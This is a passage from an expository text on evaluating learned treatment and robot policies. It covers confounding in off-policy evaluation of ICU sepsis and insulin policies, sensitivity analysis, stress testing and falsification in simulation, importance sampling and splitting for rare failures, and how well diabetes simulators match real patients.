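| Received the drug | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,700 | 34% |
| Did not receive it | 4,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 16% |

A policy of never giving the drug would appear to save 18 of every hundred patients who now receive it, although the true difference is zero. The estimate's 95% confidence interval is about 16 to 20 points, and with a million patients it would narrow to between 17.8 and 18.2. The interval measures how much the estimate would vary across samples of patients treated by the same doctors in the same way, and every such sample would contain the same bias.

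A study of steroid treatment shows how easily this can happen with real data. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, trained a policy on 3,070 patients from MIMIC-IV, a newer edition of the Boston database. Each day, for up to a week, the policy chose one of ten dose levels of glucocorticoids, which are steroids that suppress inflammation. They then tested it on 372 patients from a separate multi-hospital database, eICU. Fitted Q-evaluation gave these values, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

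| Database | Clinicians | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 1.84 (1.82–1.87) | 1.94 (1.91–1.96) |
| eICU | 1.71 (1.67–1.74) | 1.82 (1.78–1.85) |

The intervals are narrow and do not overlap in either database, but they do not account for confounding. Doctors tend to give steroids to patients who are doing badly, and if the records do not fully capture why, withholding steroids will look beneficial. The learned policy gave steroids to fewer patients than the clinicians did on every day in both databases. Agreement between the databases is only weak evidence against this bias, because doctors in both sets of hospitals probably reserve steroids for patients who worry them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that confounding may remain and describe the policy as a source of hypotheses, not a causal treatment rule.

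The study also excluded every patient with no record of steroid treatment. The data therefore contain nobody who recovered without steroids and cannot be used to estimate the effect of withholding them altogether. The reported value for the clinicians, 1.84, is also higher than the stated rewards allow. Survival earns +1 and death −1, and 38.6% of the MIMIC-IV patients died, which gives an average of 0.23. Zhang and colleagues tried adding small daily rewards for improvement, but these could add at most 1.05 over a week, for a total of about 1.3. Either the values are on a scale that the article does not define or the estimator is badly wrong.

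### How much hidden confounding would it take?

A *sensitivity analysis* estimates how strong an unrecorded influence must be to overturn a result. In the invented example, half the patients received the drug, so the analyst counts each treated patient as two people. Suppose unrecorded severity could at most double or halve the odds of treatment. A treated patient's true chance of treatment would then be between one third and two thirds, so the patient would represent between 1.5 and 3 people.

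The 1,700 deaths among treated patients would therefore represent at least 2,550 deaths if all 10,000 had received the drug, and the 800 deaths among untreated patients would represent at most 2,400 if none had, so the drug still looks harmful. If hidden severity could change the odds by a factor of four, as it does in this example, the minimum falls to 2,125 and the maximum rises to 4,000, and the drug might be harmful, useless or helpful. Once the factor is just over two, the records no longer support the conclusion that the drug is harmful.

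The method only converts an assumption about hidden confounding into a range of answers. Someone who knows the ward has to judge whether a factor of two is plausible. The range also widens quickly as the number of decisions grows. If the hidden factor is two at each of ten such decisions, a patient's true weight could be from 0.06 to 58 times the calculated weight.

*Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) builds this kind of analysis into a fitted-Q method and applies it to sepsis treatment in MIMIC-III. It starts from the premise that doctors probably acted on information missing from the database, which puts the usual assumption in doubt. None of the studies of particular policies described here reports such an analysis among its main results.

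### A policy that withdraws treatment from deteriorating patients

Some dying patients stop receiving vasopressors because the family and doctors have chosen comfort care. The records show the dose falling but don't give the reason. The AI Clinician's developers tried to exclude these patients because their doctors were no longer trying to maximise survival.

Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, tested whether a policy could learn this pattern as if it were good treatment. They compared two policies trained on MIMIC-III. The first copied the clinicians and received the previous doses as input. The second did not receive previous doses and was trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning. The copying policy matched the clinicians' doses much more closely, with a mean squared error of 0.0098 against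 0.0742. It also scored higher on fitted Q-evaluation, 65.29 against 63.43, with a reported uncertainty of about one point on each score.

Ren and Liao then varied the patients' lactate values across 15 levels, from low to very high, kept every other measurement the same, and recorded how much treatment each policy recommended. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen, and guidelines call for more intensive treatment when it is high. The second policy recommended steadily more treatment as lactate rose, with a total increase of about 10%. The copying policy recommended about 15% less treatment at moderate to high lactate, and the amount only partly recovered at the extreme values. Ren and Liao call this *toxic mimicry*.

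In another test, researchers lowered the blood pressure values given to the copying policy, first on their own and then together with a rising heart rate and rising lactate. The policy responded almost identically in the two cases. On newer records from the same hospital, it recommended less vasopressor when all three signs were worsening than when only blood pressure was falling.

The audit found a dangerous response that neither standard score had revealed, but it doesn't establish the cause. Ren and Liao had to infer that comfort care explained the pattern because the data had no labels for it. The two policies also differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which difference mattered. The lactate result comes from one training run of each policy, and changing lactate alone can create combinations of measurements that no real patient has. Ren and Liao treat the audit as a screen,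 since a policy that passes it may still fail to help patients.

### Records cut into four-hour blocks

Doctors act whenever a patient needs attention, but most studies sort the records into equal blocks of time (43 of the 50 that Frost and colleagues reviewed). Suppose a nurse measures high blood glucose at 1 p.m. and raises the insulin rate at 2 p.m. Both events fall in the block from noon to 4 p.m. If the analyst describes the patient using that same block, the description may include measurements taken after the insulin change, which the nurse could not have known. If the analyst uses the previous block instead, the glucose spike seems to follow the insulin increase it prompted. In real intensive care records, Frost and colleagues found that this second approach reversed the order of more than 70% of such pairs.

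To measure the consequences, they used a simulator with 30 virtual diabetes patients to compare each policy's estimated performance with its actual performance. They trained policies on simulated records with the original timing and on the same records cut into blocks of time. Every policy trained on four-hour blocks did worse than the policy that had produced the data, but fitted Q-evaluation on the data in blocks predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. With the original timing, its predictions for the reinforcement learning policies were reasonably accurate.

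The usual sepsis design also uses four-hour blocks, but the size of the error may differ there because the simulator timed its decisions at random, regardless of the patient's condition, and its patients were simpler than real ones. Still, the estimator and the policy learned from the same distorted records, so a good score could not reveal the distortion.

### Comparing a policy with clinicians on paper

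Researchers sometimes supplement these estimates by asking clinicians what they would have done. Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025) did this in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* for GLUCOSE, a policy that recommends hourly insulin doses on the first day after heart surgery. They trained 200 versions on 5,228 patients and kept the one with the best lower confidence bound on 920 others. On those patients, fitted Q-evaluation estimated its return at 0.0, compared with −1.29 for the clinicians. On 649 patients from other hospitals, the figures were −0.63 for GLUCOSE and −1.02 for the clinicians.

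The estimated advantage shrank from 1.29 to 0.39. The first figure was probably too high, because the same 920 patients were used to choose the best of 200 versions and to report its score. Differences between the hospitals may also explain some of the drop.

Two senior endocrinologists recommended doses for 20 patients, ten from each database, for comparison with GLUCOSE's. They could see each patient's whole record, including what happened later, while GLUCOSE used only the current state. For patients from the first database, GLUCOSE's doses differed from the endocrinologists' by an average of 0.90 units, compared with 1.97 for the doses the patients had received. For the second database, the differences were 1.90 and 2.24 units. Six other clinicians, who also had the whole records, recommended doses that were about as close to the endocrinologists' as GLUCOSE's were. Two intensive care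 specialists who did not know the source of each set of doses rated GLUCOSE's as comparable to or better than the clinicians' for safety, effectiveness and acceptability.

This is useful evidence that the recommendations are sensible. It also avoids some of the weaknesses of off-policy evaluation, since the experts could reject a dose that the estimator rated highly. But no patient received the recommended doses, so the study measured agreement with expert opinion, not effects on blood glucose. Twenty patients also provide little evidence about rare harm. In the Boston data, 7.6% of patients had dangerously low glucose, so a group of 20 would include one or two of them.

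### Rejecting policies and choosing what to test

Past records are more useful for ruling policies out than for showing that they work. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) used 36,570 hospital stays to train a policy that decides each day whether to give a loop diuretic, a drug that removes excess fluid. When the policy made every decision, all versions had an effective sample size below 10% of the validation data, and the researchers considered none viable. They then made the policy defer to clinicians in the 36 of 60 patient states where its choice seemed to make little difference. With this change, the effective sample size on the test data was 3,168 out of 6,805.

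Estimated mortality fell from 6.2% to 5.7% under the policy, with an interval that just included no change. The estimated improvement was larger among the 2,152 stays that included either of two states in which the policy always recommended diuretics and clinicians gave them only about a third of the time. In those stays, estimated mortality fell from 3.8% to 2.2%, with an effective sample size of 550. Other estimators gave similar improvements. Hidden confounding could still explain the difference, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, but a trial could test this specific change in treatment in this group of patients. The policy seldom departs from what clinicians already do, so the proposed change is modest and the estimate is relatively stable.

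OVISS, a 2025 reinforcement learning study, produced a similar hypothesis about vasopressin, which doctors often add when the vasopressor norepinephrine is not enough. According to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, the learned rule started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37 in practice. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians appraising AI studies, advises caution because the estimated mortality benefit was larger than trials would suggest. In pooled randomised trials, vasopressin and related drugs reduced the risk of death by 5%, with an interval from a 13% reduction to a 4% increase. However, those trials did not settle when to start vasopressin, and some subgroup analyses suggest that timing matters.

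The randomised trial VASSPR addresses that question directly. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes its design, which randomly assigns hospitals to start vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches either 0.1 or 0.4 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Because of the random assignment, unrecorded differences in how sick patients are should not systematically favour either threshold. Better results at the lower threshold would support starting earlier, but they would not validate the OVISS rule, which chooses when to start based on each patient's condition.

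## Searching simulations for failures and estimating how rare they are

Past records show only what followed the treatments that clinicians chose. In a simulator, testers can run the new policy itself, including in situations that nobody would deliberately create for a real patient or someone working beside a robot. Finding a failure this way harms nobody, though the same failure might not happen in reality.

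Testers use simulators to find failures and to estimate how likely they are. *Falsification* is a deliberate search for conditions under which a policy breaks a stated safety requirement, and one example is enough to show that it can. Estimating the failure probability means working out how often the policy will fail under the conditions it will meet in use. If a search produces 50 failures in 100 runs, that does not mean the failure probability is 50%, because the search picked those conditions for being dangerous. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) adds an intermediate task, finding the most likely failure.

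These methods can treat the policy as a *black box*, meaning the tester only has to run it and observe what happens. They therefore work on networks far too large for formal verification. However, a search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists.

### Turning a safety requirement into a number

If each run counts only as a pass or a fail, a search has nothing to guide it until the first failure. Testers therefore measure how close each run came to failing. Suppose a robot arm must always stay at least 0.3 metres from a person. The *robustness* of a run is its smallest margin at any moment:

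ρ = min over t of [d(t) − 0.3]

where d(t) is the distance at time t. If the distance shrinks from 0.62 to 0.34 metres and then grows again, ρ is 0.04 and the arm passes by 4 centimetres. If the closest distance is 0.27 metres, ρ is −0.03 and the arm has broken the requirement. An optimiser can now look for conditions that make ρ smaller and stop when it falls below zero. For an insulin policy that must never let glucose fall below 54 milligrams per decilitre, ρ is the lowest simulated glucose value minus 54.

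Formal languages such as signal temporal logic extend this to more complex requirements. The margin for an "always" requirement is the smallest margin over time, and for an "eventually" requirement it is the largest. In an example from Corso and colleagues, two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Either separation is enough, so the margin at each moment is the larger of the horizontal distance minus 500 and the vertical distance minus 100. When a requirement mixes units, such as metres and newtons, one quantity can dominate the result, so testers may have to rescale the quantities.

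### Random and guided search

Random search draws conditions at random, runs the policy and repeats. If 1 in 10,000 possible conditions causes a failure, finding the first failure takes 10,000 runs on average. Random search also doesn't use the results of earlier runs to choose the next conditions. *Simulated annealing* instead makes a random change to the current conditions and keeps it if robustness falls. It occasionally keeps a change that raises robustness, which helps it move away from conditions where every small change makes the run safer.

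*Bayesian optimisation* suits slow simulators because it is designed to get as much information as possible from each run. It fits a statistical model to the results so far that predicts the robustness of untested conditions and how uncertain each prediction is. Suppose the model predicts a margin of 5 centimetres in bright light, with a standard deviation of 1, and a margin of 9 centimetres in dim light, with a standard deviation of 5. One common rule subtracts two standard deviations from each prediction, which gives 3 and −1, and tests the condition with the lower result. The next run would therefore use dim light, even though the predicted margin there is larger. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) uses a model of this kind both to search for failures and to estimate their probability.

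All of these methods are less effective when conditions change during the episode. If a simulated hand can change its movement ten times a second, a 30-second episode requires choosing 300 values, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the episode's length.

### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive stress testing* chooses the disturbances one step at a time. It trains a second agent by reinforcement learning to control the surroundings and make the policy fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, argue that finding any failure is often too easy, because an oncoming car can always swerve into the test vehicle's lane at the last moment. They look for the most likely sequence of disturbances x₀, x₁, … that ends in failure:

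maximise p(x₀|s₀) × p(x₁|s₁) × … × p(x_{T−1}|s_{T−1}), provided that the final state s_T is a failure

Here p(x|s) is the probability density of disturbance x in state s, according to a model of the surroundings. The agent receives log p(x|s) as its reward at each step, because adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities. At the end of the run, it receives a bonus R if the policy failed, or −d if it didn't, where d measures how far the run was from a failure.

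For example, suppose a person's hand rests 18 centimetres outside the arm's 0.3-metre limit, and the arm will pass in 1.8 seconds. Every tenth of a second, the hand moves towards or away from the arm by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1 centimetre. The policy does not respond to the hand, so it fails if the 18 movements bring the hand at least 18 centimetres closer. The likelihood of a sequence of movements is proportional to exp(−Σx²/2), where x is each movement in centimetres.

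A hand that moves 2 centimetres at each of nine steps and then stops has Σx² = 36. A hand that drifts 1 centimetre at each of the 18 steps has Σx² = 18. Both end exactly at the limit, so they have the same robustness, but the slow drift is e⁹, or about 8,100, times as likely. It is the most likely failure, and from it an engineer would learn that the policy needs to respond to slow movements as well as sudden ones.

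If the bonus is too small, the search can miss the failure. Leaving out a constant, the step rewards add up to −9 for the slow drift and 0 for a hand that never moves. If d is in metres, the motionless hand's final score is −0.18. With a bonus of 5, the drift would score −4, so the agent would learn to keep the hand still. The tester could mistake this for evidence that the policy is safe.

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, the family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. One prototype was a compiled program with a hidden internal state, so their agent chose seeds for the simulator's random-number generator instead of choosing the disturbances directly. Replaying the same seeds recreates the same encounter, so the search can return to any earlier point and try different seeds from there. They also developed a version of the method that looks for cases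 where one system fails and another does not. A developer could use it to check whether retraining has introduced new failures.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) found that deep reinforcement learning discovered failures that were more likely to occur than those found by the earlier tree search, and used less computing. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to steer several ships towards one with a collision-avoidance system. The agent has a memory of earlier observations to compensate for parts of the simulation it cannot observe, and its reward discourages abrupt manoeuvres that real ships would be unlikely to make. The agent remained effective when they replaced the collision-avoidance system with another version.

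### Searches on trained agents and treatment policies

Software engineers have adapted their search methods to policies trained by reinforcement learning. *Gimitest* (2026), which presents a tool for testing these policies, describes the aim as finding states or settings from which the agent fails at its task. Some of the search methods use genetic algorithms, which combine and alter the most promising test cases to produce new ones.

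In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler and colleagues (2022) first searched for any sequence of actions that completes a level of Super Mario Bros. When the search reached a dead end, it backed up and tried another action. The states where it backed up are good places to test an agent, because a wrong move there can make failure unavoidable. The researchers also generated many varied ways of playing the level to test how well agents perform from unfamiliar situations.

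In their sepsis audit, Ren and Liao ran a simple search for failures in a treatment policy by varying patients' lactate values, but they examined only the policy's immediate recommendations. To find harm that builds up over several doses, a tester needs a simulated patient who responds to treatment, like the virtual diabetes patients Frost and colleagues used.

An adaptive stress test of an insulin policy could control meal sizes, errors in the patient's carbohydrate estimates and errors in the glucose sensor. A patient is much more likely to take insulin for a full lunch and eat only half of it than to have a sensor that reads far too high all day. If both lead to dangerously low glucose, the test should report the half-eaten lunch first.

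### Recent searches on robots

Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, used simulation to map the conditions under which a robot arm stops working. The arm was a Franka Panda running a scripted pick-and-place controller, not a learned policy. Kim varied eight conditions, including the friction and mass of the object and the number of obstacles. The first 10,000 runs covered the chosen ranges evenly, and the arm succeeded in 33.3% of them. Another 10,000 runs concentrated on ranges where the success rate had been between 30% and 70%. (A further 10,000 runs used a different arm.)

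A model trained on all 20,000 Franka runs ranked a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success 78.0% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a model without the second stage. Kim attributes the gain to concentrating on the boundary. However, the paper says in one place that the comparison model used only the first stage and in another that it used 20,000 evenly spread runs. If it used only the first stage, the small improvement could be due to the full model having twice as much data.

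Kim suggests a friction coefficient above 0.49 as an operating limit, but only half the runs succeed at 0.49, a rate no factory would accept. Runs succeeded more often as friction increased, but at the highest friction levels the most common failure was a collision. The 33.3% success rate depends on the ranges Kim chose, so it is not an estimate for any real factory.

Kim also ran seven vision-language-action models on 68 fixed scenarios, and none completed any of them. The scripted controller completed all 68. One of the models had scored 97.65% on a standard benchmark in a different simulator. Kim argues that the scripted controller's success rules out a fault in the test set-up, but that controller doesn't depend on interpreting camera images or converting a model's outputs into joint movements, so a fault in either step could still have contributed to the models' failures. The model with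 the high benchmark score had no collisions, while another collided in 66 of 68 runs. The lack of collisions doesn't show that the first model is safe for real work, because an arm that always misses the object may also avoid collisions.

When each test on the real system is expensive, a cheaper one can help to choose which tests to run. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, call the cheap system the proxy and the expensive one the target. Their method trains a model on the target results so far and corrects its predictions with results from the proxy. In simplified form, the predicted severity for a group of similar scenarios is

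average of (predicted target severity − β × proxy severity) + β × average proxy severity in extra runs

The first average uses scenarios that have both values, and the second uses additional runs on the proxy alone. The factor β depends on how closely the two systems agree. If the proxy is uninformative, β is close to zero and the method makes little use of the proxy. The method also prioritises scenarios unlike those already tested, so that it doesn't keep finding the same failure.

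Parashar and colleagues report finding up to twice as many failures as competing methods, but most of the gains in their detailed results are smaller. On a four-legged robot that had to follow speed commands, about 60% of the tests their method selected produced failures, compared with 50% for the main competitor. More importantly, about 20% of their method's tests produced failures in the most severe category, while none of the competitor's did. They repeated this experiment only twice, with 30 target tests each time.

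The proxy helped most when it resembled the target. On a task that tests vehicle detection in real driving images, the proxy used synthetic copies of the images, and its correlation with the target was about 0.5. With the same number of samples, moderately severe failures made up 24% of the selected tests with the proxy and 14% without it. On a motion-planning task, the correlation was about 0.15, and the proxy added little. On the image task, removing the steps that encourage variety raised the share of these failures to 32%, but the failures were much more alike. A developer who wants to fix different faults may therefore prefer the smaller, more varied set of failures.

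In *RedVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for physically unsafe behaviour in six vision-language-action models. They added one hazard to an ordinary simulated scene, left the instruction unchanged and kept the task possible. The models behaved unsafely in 64.9% to 95.5% of episodes, depending on the model. In most of these episodes the robot was working on its task, so the results don't simply reflect models that had stopped functioning. On real Franka arms, two of the models behaved unsafely in more than 80% of trials, with ten trials per task.

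These percentages measure how often a search could provoke unsafe behaviour, not how often it would happen in a kitchen or factory. They do show that success on ordinary tasks is a poor guide to safety. OpenVLA-OFT completed 97.1% of ordinary tasks and the older OpenVLA 76.5%, but the newer model behaved unsafely more often in the altered scenes (90.5% compared with 64.9%). Zhang and colleagues suggest that better instruction-following may itself make unsafe behaviour more likely. They also used the failures to train a monitor that stops the robot. It reduced unsafe behaviour from 90.9% to 31.4% on familiar tasks and from 98.3% to 46.7% on new ones, but lowered ordinary task success by 4 and 10 percentage points.

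### Why plain sampling is too slow

To estimate a failure probability, a tester needs a model of how often each disturbance occurs in use. The simplest method draws N sequences of disturbances from that model and counts the share that end in failure. If the true probability is p, the standard error of this estimate is √(p(1 − p)/N). Dividing by p gives the relative error, which for rare failures is close to

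1/√(Np)

If a policy fails with probability p, N simulated runs produce Np failures on average. Estimating p with a relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, which takes ten million runs if p is 1 in 100,000. Kim's 30,000 runs took about 13.5 hours on one graphics card, and at that speed ten million would take about six months.

By the rule of three, about 300,000 runs without a failure would show that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. But a policy whose true rate is just under that limit would probably fail at least once in that many runs.

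### Importance sampling and splitting

Importance sampling, which off-policy evaluation applies to patient records, can also speed up the estimation of a failure probability. The tester makes failures more common in the simulator and then uses weights to correct for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability of a sequence of disturbances x in real use, and let F(x) be 1 if the policy fails and 0 if it doesn't. The failure probability is the sum of p(x)F(x) over all sequences. Multiplying and dividing by another distribution q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

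P = Σ p(x)F(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × F(x)

The expression on the right is the average of [p(x)/q(x)] × F(x) when the sequences come from q. The tester can therefore draw N sequences from q and calculate

P̂ = (1/N) Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] F(xᵢ)

The estimate is unbiased as long as q can produce every failure that p can. The tester can choose q here, unlike with patient records, where clinicians have already determined which treatments appear in the data. The ideal q would produce only failures, in proportion to their real probabilities, and a single run would give P exactly. Constructing this q would require already knowing P, so practical methods try to approximate it.

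In the example of the drifting hand, the true failure probability is 1.1 in 100,000. If the tester shifts the average movement at each step from zero to 1 centimetre towards the arm, about half of the runs end in failure. If the hand moves S centimetres in total, the weight p/q is exp(9 − S), so a run that just reaches the limit counts as 0.00012 of a failure. About 480 runs give a relative error of 10%, compared with nine million for plain sampling.

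This efficiency depends on knowing where the failures are. Suppose another part of the arm passes on the far side of the hand, so that a drift of 18 centimetres in the opposite direction is also a failure. The true probability doubles to 2.2 in 100,000, but under the shifted distribution the hand drifts that far in the opposite direction only about once in 10¹⁷ runs. The tester would almost certainly see only one kind of failure and report 1.1 in 100,000, with an apparent error of 10%. The estimator is still unbiased in theory, because each of the missing failures would carry a weight of about 500 billion, but they are too rare to appear in any practical number of runs.

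A falsification search can help by finding different kinds of failure first, so that q includes them all. Testers can also mix in some plain sampling, though it would not reveal failures this rare in a few hundred runs. Large weights and a small effective sample size are warning signs, but neither would appear here, because the runs that would carry huge weights would not occur.

The *cross-entropy method* finds a suitable q automatically. It runs a batch of simulations, keeps the ones closest to failure, and adjusts q to produce more like them, weighting each run to correct for the difference between q and the real probabilities. In the example with one kind of failure, keeping the closest tenth of runs raises the average total drift from zero to about 7, 14 and then 19 centimetres over three rounds.

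*Splitting* breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. Suppose one run in ten in the first batch comes within 20 centimetres of the limit. The tester copies those runs up to that moment and continues each copy with new random disturbances. If one in ten of these comes within 15 centimetres, the tester copies those and repeats the process. If there are five such stages and the last ends in failure, the estimated probability is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Under ideal conditions, 4,500 runs per stage, or 22,500 in total, give a relative error of about 10%. The method works less well when failures happen without warning. If a camera suddenly goes blank, for example, the arm may hit someone without first passing through the intermediate stages in the usual way.

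### Crash rates in simulated traffic

The best-known demonstration of these ideas is *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023), which trained a neural network to make the simulated cars around a test vehicle perform risky manoeuvres at well-chosen moments. Most moments in traffic are harmless and provide little information about crashes. In a preliminary experiment, removing them cut 99.3% of the time steps from the training data, and the network then learned to cause crashes where standard reinforcement learning had failed. In the main experiments, the reward favoured manoeuvres that reduced the variance of the estimated crash rate.

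On a simulated two-lane highway, each test episode covered 400 metres. The test vehicle crashed in about 1 in 6.3 million episodes in ordinary traffic and about 1 in 310 in the more dangerous traffic. Weighting the results to correct for the added danger brought the two estimates of the crash rate into agreement, to within the precision of the experiment. Estimating the rate to within 30% took an average of 91,000 tests in the more dangerous traffic, compared with 190 million in ordinary traffic. At a simulated roundabout, the number of tests needed fell from 8.9 million to about 3,800. Feng and colleagues also drove a real car on test tracks while its software responded to simulated traffic.

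A separate run of 234 million episodes of ordinary traffic confirmed the weighted estimate. An alternative training method made crashes much more frequent during training, which looked like progress, but its estimate of the crash rate was too low. Without the ordinary-traffic episodes for comparison, a tester might not have noticed the error.

Several of the same researchers have since proposed using the approach for independent safety tests. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) combine it with fixed scenarios similar to a human driving test. The fixed scenarios test basic skills such as following another car, while the simulated traffic is used to estimate the crash rate and may reveal unanticipated failures. The researchers include ordinary situations because, in a study they cite, more than 90%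 of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Neither test requires access to the manufacturer's software.

Feng and colleagues based their traffic model on large records of ordinary driving. Someone testing a robot arm would need similar records of how people move around it. Small errors in the model can matter more than the sampling error. If the standard deviation of the hand's movements is 1.2 centimetres instead of 1, the failure probability rises by a factor of 18, from 1.1 to about 20 in 100,000. Running more simulations with the wrong standard deviation would not correct this error.

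### When a search finds nothing

A search can only find failures that involve the conditions the tester chose to vary. Kim's eight conditions do not include a person, so even a perfect search over them could not show whether the arm would hit one. Adding conditions makes the search harder. Eight conditions with ten values each give 100 million combinations, and 10,000 runs are only enough to test every combination of about three values per condition.

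Corso and colleagues describe ways to measure how thoroughly a set of tests covers the space of possible conditions. One is *dispersion*, the radius of the largest region that contains no test. A small value means that every possible condition is close to a tested one, but the policy may still behave differently in the two, since a network can change its action abruptly between two similar images.

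Developers can also test the search itself by building a fault into a copy of the policy, such as ignoring hands that approach from one side in dim light, and running the search many times without giving it the fault's location. If the search usually misses the fault, finding nothing in the real policy is weak evidence that the policy has no similar fault. If it finds the fault in 19 of 20 attempts, a clean result is reasonable evidence against other faults that are about as large and as easy to reach. The policy could still have faults that occur only in a smaller set of conditions.

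## How far simulated patients and simulated robots match reality

No simulator matches reality exactly, and how much the differences matter depends on what the tester wants to learn. Suppose three robot policies succeed in 90%, 80% and 60% of real trials and in 60%, 50% and 30% of simulated ones. The simulator ranks them correctly, and the correlation between real and simulated success rates is 1. A developer who only has to pick the best policy can rely on the simulator. But the best policy fails in 10% of real trials and 40% of simulated ones, so the simulator cannot show whether that policy is reliable enough to use.

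Matching success rates can still mislead, because a robot arm that fails in simulation by missing a part might fail in reality by hitting someone's hand. Validating a simulator therefore means comparing it with reality on whatever the deployment decision depends on, which may be the ranking of policies, the failure rate or the kind of failure.

### Virtual patients with type 1 diabetes

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, so they have to take it. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, low blood glucose that can lead to confusion, seizures or death. An *artificial pancreas* links a glucose sensor to an insulin pump through a controller that sets the doses. Researchers usually test these controllers on a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova.

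Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014), in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, describe it as a set of equations that track glucose and insulin through the body. For glucose in the blood, the equation is

dGp/dt = EGP + Ra − Uii − E − k₁Gp + k₂Gt

Here Gp is the glucose in the blood and Gt the glucose in the tissues. The liver adds glucose at rate EGP and the gut at rate Ra. The brain and red blood cells use it at rate Uii, and the kidneys remove it at rate E. The last two terms describe glucose moving from the blood into the tissues and back. Other equations describe how insulin reduces the liver's output and increases the tissues' use of glucose.

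A virtual patient is one set of values for the constants in these equations, drawn at random from a statistical distribution. The simulator has 100 virtual adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. For the first version, the developers had reliable distributions only for adults without diabetes. They kept the variation between those people and changed the averages, for example by assuming that children respond more strongly to insulin than adults. For the 2013 version, they discarded candidates with implausible values and any whose combination of values lay beyond the 95th percentile of distance from the average. This removes impossible patients but may also remove rare but realistic ones, who matter most in a search for the worst case.

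The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the diabetes simulator as a substitute for animal trials on 18 January 2008, according to slides by Cobelli (2022), one of its developers. The simulator did not replace human trials, but by the end of May two had been approved based entirely on simulated tests. *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes* reports that nobody has since used animal experiments to design artificial pancreas algorithms.

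In those trials, patients on closed-loop control had hypoglycaemia much more often than the virtual patients did, as *The university of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator matches the glucose traces* (2014) reports. The simulator had therefore understated the main danger of giving too much insulin. Part of the reason was that the 2008 equations left out insulin's stronger effect when glucose is already low. The 2013 version multiplies insulin's effect on the tissues by (1 + r₁ × risk), where r₁ is a constant and "risk" is zero at normal glucose and grows as glucose falls. It also adds glucagon, the hormone that raises glucose.

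The developers compared the new version of the simulator with 96 after-meal glucose records from 24 patients and found a similar frequency of hypoglycaemia. They used only the virtual adults, so the comparison provides no direct evidence about the virtual children and adolescents.

Other parts of daily life were still missing. Dalla Man and colleagues state that the FDA accepted the 2008 and 2013 versions only for single meals, and that simulations of several meals would be unrealistic because a virtual patient's constants never change. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* points out that in those versions, the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner. A 2017 version added changes in insulin sensitivity over the day and the rise in glucose that many patients have before dawn. According to *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy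 for type 1 diabetes patients*, exercise, which can lower glucose sharply, is also absent. That article uses a different simulator, based on 20 patients observed during meals and exercise.

The simulator can run a day of closed-loop control in under two seconds, according to the review *Diabetes Technology*. The review recommends simulation for testing extreme situations and ruling out poor controllers, but warns that good performance in simulation does not guarantee good performance in patients.

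### Insulin controllers trained on virtual patients

Reinforcement learning suits this simulator well, because a policy can make thousands of dosing mistakes without harming anyone. Zhao, Chaw and colleagues (2025), in *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning*, trained a policy that sets the insulin dose from the past hour of glucose readings. It receives no information about meals. A separate safety rule then multiplies the dose by

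(G / 112.5) × (G / G_prev)²

where G is the latest reading in milligrams per decilitre, G_prev is the one before it and 112.5 is the target. If glucose rises from 140 to 150, the rule increases the dose by 53%. Below 80, it stops the insulin. The rule also reduces doses at night.

The controller was tested for ten simulated days on each of 30 virtual patients, using an open-source copy of the UVA/Padova simulator. The median patient's glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL for 87.5% of the time, compared with 76.5% under a conventional controller that was given the amount of carbohydrate each patient ate. The median patient's glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 0.75% of the time, versus 2.87% under the conventional controller, and never fell below 50 mg/dL.

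The policies worked well on the virtual patients, but there are reasons not to expect the same in people. Zhao and colleagues trained a separate policy for each virtual patient and tested it on that same patient, so the test provides no evidence about how a policy would treat someone new. Researchers also couldn't train a policy this way on a real patient, because learning took more than 4,000 simulated days, or about 11 years, and treatment often failed during that time.

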